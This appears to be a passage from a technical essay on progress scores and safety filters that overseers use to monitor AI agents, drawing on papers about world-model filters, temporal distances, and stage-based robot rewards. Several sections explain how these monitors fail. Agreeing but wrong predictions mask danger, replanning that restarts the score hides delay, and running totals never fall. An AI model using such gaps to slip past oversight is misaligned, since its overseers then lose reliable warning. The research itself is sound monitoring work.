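A check on a proposed action is only as reliable as the prediction it uses. In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) tested a simulated car that moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery area as it had in training. The world model underestimated how far the car would travel, so the existing filters intervened too late and the car crashed. One of them used disagreement among several predictions as a warning sign, but the disagreement stayed low because the predictions were all wrong in the same way.

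Cao and Bansal measure the error by comparing each predicted latent with the latent from the next camera image. Their filter uses the lowest V within a radius of the next prediction, and the radius grows when recent errors have been large. In the slippery area, this made the filter intervene earlier, and the car avoided the obstacle. The filter also starts out cautious, before many errors have been measured, which is important because a single irreversible action, such as a deletion, may come without any earlier errors to learn from.

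A world model can also lose the information that distinguishes a safe action from an unsafe one. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (Mootz, Amani and Akhavian, 2026) groups similar latents and actions into cells and defines *overlap* as the share of safe actions whose cell also contains an unsafe one. If 20 of 100 safe actions share a cell with an unsafe one, a filter that makes one decision per cell must refuse at least those 20 to block every unsafe action in the data. In a navigation task, a separate encoder trained only on safety labels had the lowest overlap of three designs, and its filter refused the fewest safe actions.

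A separate encoder can recover details that the world model discarded, but not details missing from the observation. If a coding agent's log doesn't show whether a backup exists, a deletion could be harmless or disastrous, and a filter based only on the log can't distinguish the two cases. The overseer would do better to hold the command and check for a backup.

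## What happens when there are several routes or outcomes?

A temporal distance can jump, stall or rise during a run that ends well. This can happen when an agent takes a longer route that still reaches the goal, repeats an action that works only occasionally, or finishes in a good state that differs from the reference goal.

### When the agent chooses the route

Suppose an agent comes to a fork. One route reaches the goal in 10 steps and the other in 90, and the recorded agents took each equally often. The expected time is (10 + 90)/2 = 50 steps. For the successor distance with γ = 0.99,

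E[γᴴ] = ½(0.99¹⁰ + 0.99⁹⁰) ≈ ½(0.904 + 0.405) ≈ 0.655.

The distance is −log 0.655 ≈ 0.424, which converts to 42 steps, but no run takes 42 steps, or the average of 50. Once the agent has turned, the reading changes abruptly to about 10 or 90, although nothing has gone wrong.

These jumps cancel out over many runs for the expected time, because 10 and 90 average 50. The successor distance, however, rises from 42 to an average of 50, so an overseer would see the average reading get eight steps worse at every such fork, even if the agents behave exactly as recorded.

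Suppose an agent reaches a fork where one route to the goal takes 10 steps and the other takes 90. The best-policy distance at the fork is 10 steps, since the best policy takes the short route. If the agent takes the long route and can't turn back, it appears to lose 80 steps of progress at once. If it can turn back, the distance rises gradually. After k steps on the long route, the distance is the smaller of 90 − k (continuing ahead) and k + 10 (returning through the fork). It therefore climbs from 10 to 50 over the first 40 steps, then falls.

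That increase correctly measures the time the choice adds, but it isn't evidence of a malfunction. A coding agent that sends a change for review instead of releasing it immediately also takes a longer route, and an overseer who stopped it for that reason would be penalising caution.

The fork also weakens the progress residual of Bhardwaj and colleagues. If the starting distance and the expected duration are both 50 steps, every run on the long route has a residual of (90 − 50)/50 = 0.80, so a threshold of 0.20 would flag all of them. Calibrating on both routes would raise the threshold to 0.80. An agent stuck five steps from the end of the short route would then trigger the alarm only after step 85, five steps sooner than a timer that allowed for the long route. If the overseer knew which route the agent was on, an expected duration of 10 steps and a threshold of 0.20 would catch the same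 agent at step 8.

### When chance decides

Suppose an agent needs a file from an unreliable server. Each attempt takes one step and succeeds with probability 0.05. A failed attempt changes nothing, so the agent can try again.

The expected time T satisfies T = 1 + 0.95T, because the agent always spends one step and is back where it started 95% of the time. This gives T = 20. For the successor distance, write x for E[γᴴ]. After one step, the agent is either at the goal or facing the same situation again, so

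x = γ(0.05 + 0.95x), and x = 0.0495/0.0595 ≈ 0.832 for γ = 0.99.

The distance is −log 0.832 ≈ 0.184, or 18.3 steps. It is slightly below 20 because discounting favours early arrivals.

Quasimetric RL pushes states apart while keeping recorded steps short. If it enforces its constraints exactly, it gives a distance of 1 to the goal, because a single recorded success limits that distance to at most 1. The nineteen failures for every success have no effect. Each is a step from a state to itself, and Wang and colleagues note that this distance is always zero, so such steps can never violate the constraint. If the recordings contain no success, which has a 36% chance with 20 attempts, nothing limits the distance.

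If the recordings contained only attempts at this download, the looser constraint that Wang and colleagues use in practice could raise the reading to about 2.1 steps, still far below 20.

The distance is optimistic because it reflects which outcomes are possible and ignores how often they happen. Steccanella and colleagues define distance this way, as the earliest step at which the agent has a nonzero chance of reaching the goal. An overseer can treat this number as a lower bound on arrival time, but it is a poor forecast and can rank options wrongly. For example, an alternative that always takes 15 steps is faster on average than the server, but its exact quasimetric distance is 14 steps longer.

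Regression on recorded time gaps can underestimate the number of steps here too. It gives 20 steps if every recording continues until the download succeeds, but about 3.8 if recordings stop after ten attempts, because the runs that never succeeded supply no labels.

Even a correct distance stays constant while the agent keeps trying, since another failure doesn't change the expected time from that point. The overseer then has to tell bad luck from a stall. About one run in twenty needs more than 59 attempts, nearly three times the average, so an overseer who wants few false alarms has to wait through many failures before deciding that the agent has stalled.

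### Replies to the objection about chance

A distance can be far too short even without the trap in Akella's example, as the server example shows. Akella's thesis remedied this by estimating a separate probability of arrival for each number of steps, but it also found that maximising the chance of reaching the goal gives agents only a weak incentive to arrive sooner.

Myers and colleagues' successor distance addresses the same weakness of step counts. Benjamin Eysenbach worked on both the successor distance paper and the workshop version of Akella's thesis, so the two are better read as successive steps than as competing approaches. In their 2025 paper on temporal metric distillation, Myers and colleagues state that earlier quasimetric methods fail in stochastic settings or on data from suboptimal agents. For the server, their own condition on the next state is the equation for x above, so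 with ideal training their method would give 18.3 steps.

The experiments don't isolate this advantage well. In an ant maze with random teleporters and camera images as input, temporal metric distillation reached 38.5% of goals, contrastive RL 31.7% and quasimetric RL 1.4%. But quasimetric RL reached only 0.6% in a large image-based maze without teleporters, so randomness can't be the main reason it failed. Wang and colleagues also got strong results from camera images on simulated robot-arm tasks, even though such images hide part of the state and so make outcomes look random. None of these experiments compared the distances with actual arrival times.

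Temporal metric distillation also requires choosing how much weight to give its extra conditions. Myers and colleagues base this choice partly on how much randomness they expect in the environment, and an overseer may not know this for a new task.

### Many acceptable endings

If a coding agent's overseer uses one acceptable program as the reference goal, the distance measures how hard that particular program is to reach.

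Suppose every run succeeds in ten steps but ends in one of 100 equally likely acceptable states. The chance of reaching any given state is 1%, which adds 458 steps to its successor distance at γ = 0.99. An example of success drawn from these states is therefore 468 steps away at the start. If the agent can't leave the state it ends in, a run that finishes in a different acceptable state is infinitely far from the example, just like a run in a dead end.

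The overseer needs the distance to the whole set G of acceptable states:

d(s, G) = −log E[γ^H(G)],

where H(G) is the time until the run first enters any state in G. In the example this gives ten steps. Taking the smallest of the 100 separate distances would still give 468, because the probabilities have to be added before taking the logarithm. The smallest distance is correct only when the agent can choose its ending and chance plays no part.

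Quasimetric RL can learn the distance to a set with a small change to the data. Wang and colleagues add one artificial state that stands for "any acceptable ending", and a recorded step into it from every state that qualifies. In their MountainCar test, the goal was a range of positions and speeds at the top of the hill. They added 240 such steps to 199,888 real ones, and the trained agent scored 95.89 out of 100 on reaching the top. (If the artificial step costs as much as a real one, the distance is one step too long.)

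This requires a rule for deciding which states qualify. A test suite can provide that rule for code, though the rule is only as good as the tests. There is no obvious equivalent for "a clear report". *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes two related approaches that relax the requirement. One gives the agent a probability distribution over goals, and the other uses examples of success to estimate how likely the agent is to produce something like them. But if the examples all show one kind of solution, a valid alternative may still look far away.

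Subtasks that can be done in any order cause a milder problem. Ten independent subtasks can be done in 3,628,800 orders, but there are only 1,024 combinations of finished and unfinished subtasks. A model that estimates distance from the current state has to learn about the combinations, and the triangle inequality can help it connect combinations that appear in different recordings. A model that reads the whole history of a run, as language-model agents do, has to learn that different orders can lead to the same state.

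### Detours that look like setbacks

A correct best-policy distance falls by one with every step of the shortest route, including steps that seem to lead away from the goal. A necessary detour looks like a setback only when the score measures something other than this distance or the state omits relevant information.

Suppose the agent is in cell 5 of the corridor and the goal is cell 10, but the last door is locked and the key is in cell 0. The agent needs 5 steps to fetch the key and then 10 to reach the goal. Counting cells to the goal gives 5 at the start and 10 at the key, as if the agent had gone backwards. A network trained to predict recorded time gaps from the cell number alone learns an average. The agent passes through cell 5 once with 15 steps left and once with 5, so the network's estimate there is 10. The estimate is also 10 in cells 0 to 4, so it stays at 10 for the first ten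 steps and then drops to 4 in cell 6. If the network's input also includes whether the agent has the key, the estimate falls steadily from 15 to 0.

Robots make similar detours when they pull back to get a better grip. Liang and colleagues compare three types of progress score in this situation. A score based on resemblance to the goal may fall because the hand moves away. One trained on elapsed time may rise whether or not pulling back helps. One that uses a written procedure can count this as progress if the procedure includes the new grip.

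### What the remedies require

The table compares what an overseer would have to supply, beyond recordings and a goal, to make a score handle branches better.

| Remedy | Extra information | What a new task needs |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast all likely arrival times | None, if the recorded agents choose as this one does | No new labels |
| Use a set of goals | A rule for, or examples of, acceptable endings | A new rule or examples |
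| Measure along the agent's plan | The plan, in a form the distance model can use | A new plan from the agent |
| Score stages of one task | A list of stages and labelled recordings | A new list and labels |
| Build stages from a shared vocabulary | A vocabulary of movements or conditions that covers the task | No new vocabulary if the old one is enough |

Forecasting a distribution keeps the signal closest to task-agnostic. At the fork, the reachability curve rises to 50% at step 10 and 100% at step 90, so it shows both routes. After the agent turns, the overseer can compare the new distance with the earlier forecast. A jump to 90 steps needs no alarm because it had a 50% chance under the forecast, while a jump to 200 steps had no chance. But if the recorded agents always took the short route, the forecast would wrongly rule out 90 steps as well.

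*Search on the Replay Buffer* learns such a forecast in a particularly simple way. It divides the probability among bins for different numbers of steps, and each step towards the goal shifts the probability one bin closer to zero steps. Akella uses a related rule: the chance of being at the goal ten steps from now equals the average chance, after the next step, of being there nine steps later. Training on this rule one step at a time sometimes made the agent worse, but applying it over several steps almost always helped. Akella's method also puts all late arrivals in a final bin, so with 50 bins the overseer would know that the long route takes about 50 steps or more, but not that it takes 90.

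Reducing the distribution back to one number loses much of the benefit. With α = 1, the soft minimum that Hejna and colleagues use gives 10.7 steps at the fork and 3.6 for the unreliable server, so it hides the long route and most of the expected retries.

### Measuring along the agent's plan

If the agent states its route in advance, the overseer can add up the distances between the points on it. If the agent at the fork announces the long route, the reading starts at 90 steps and then falls steadily. In the corridor, adding the distance to the key (5 steps) and the distance from the key to the goal (10 steps) gives the correct total of 15, even if the distance model does not represent keys. The overseer can also compare the plan with the best-policy distance. At the fork, the plan is 80 steps longer, which is a reason to ask about it before the agent sets off.

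Adding up the travel times for each leg of a route is valid only if the agent pursues each subgoal in turn. Wang and colleagues prove that an agent's own travel times need not obey the triangle inequality. For example, an agent might reach a waypoint when told to go there, and reach the goal from the waypoint, but fail when given only the final goal.

ProcVLM, one of the models that Liang and colleagues survey, uses the instruction and the run so far to generate the remaining actions, then estimates progress from them. It needs no stage labels when in use. However, Liang and colleagues warn that if the generated actions are wrong, the score can rise smoothly while the robot carries out the wrong task.

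Replanning can also hide delay. If an agent writes a new 20-step plan every 20 steps and the overseer restarts the progress score each time, the agent never looks late. The overseer should keep the original expected duration, or at least add the time already spent to every new forecast.

### Scoring the stages of a task

Stage-based scores rely on people's knowledge of the task instead of the agent's plan. In *SARM*, Chen, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained one for a robot that folds T-shirts. Some shirts take much longer to flatten than others, so labels based on elapsed time could give the same flattened shirt a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

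Their solution is to have people mark where each stage begins and ends. If stage k takes a share āₖ of the time on average, a frame that is a fraction τ of the way through it gets the label

y = ā₁ + … + āₖ₋₁ + āₖτ.

If flattening takes half the task's time on average, a flattened shirt always gets a progress value of 0.5. One network identifies the current stage from video and the robot's joint positions, and another estimates progress within that stage.

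Chen and colleagues tested the score on 36 real robot runs, split equally among successes, partial successes and failures. SARM classified 35 correctly, compared with 27 for ReWiND, which learns from elapsed time and rewound videos. A version of SARM trained on only the 200 most finely labelled recordings got 20 right, because the real runs included failed grasps, recoveries and back-and-forth movements that were rare in its training data.

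A second task, unloading dishes, tests branching more directly. The number and position of the dishes vary, and the robot may or may not pass a dish from one arm to the other. SARM classified 30 of 36 runs correctly and ReWiND 28, too small a difference to show that stages helped. SARM also rejected two of the twelve successes, while ReWiND accepted them all. Both tests use scores from the whole run, so they don't measure how early either model would detect a problem.

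The formula assumes a fixed order. Suppose a task has two stages, A and B, each worth half, and the agent does B first. Its score rises from 0.5 to 1, drops to 0 when it starts A, and ends at 0.5. If the agent skips an optional stage, the score jumps by that stage's whole share. Adding up the shares of all finished stages would fix the order problem, but the model would have to recognise which stages are finished as well as the current one. SARM can't learn about other orders from its training data, because Chen and colleagues discarded every recording that lacked the full sequence of stages.

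*SARM2* (2026) uses the same stage estimator for many manipulation tasks, which reduces the need for new labels. The estimator sorts the robot's behavior into 22 classes based on simple actions. This makes the score more general, but none of the classes cover a coding agent's work.

Temporal logic formulas can specify whether order matters. "Eventually A, and eventually B" allows either order, while "eventually A, and after that eventually B" allows only one. *Video2STL* (Atasever, Azbijari and colleagues, 2026) uses a vision-language model to write such formulas from a video of a successful performance. The formulas use a fixed vocabulary of conditions, such as "grasped" and "at goal", and the model must report any important concept the vocabulary lacks. The method then uses successful robot runs to set the numerical thresholds, such as how close counts as "near".

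A single video can't show whether its order was necessary. Someone who puts down a fork before a plate could have done the reverse. Atasever and colleagues reduce the risk of mistaking an incidental order for a required one by testing each formula on held-out successful runs and dropping any formula that doesn't fit them. This works only if those runs include the other valid orders.

Robots trained with these formulas reached the goal at some point in 85.8% of attempts, averaged over four manipulation tasks, compared with 81.5% for the benchmark's own hand-written reward. Only 67.0% of attempts were still successful at the end, so in nearly one in five the robot reached the goal and then lost it. The part of the reward that tracks progress is given only once for each new stage, to stop a robot from collecting it repeatedly. If an overseer used the running total as a progress score, it would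 therefore never fall.
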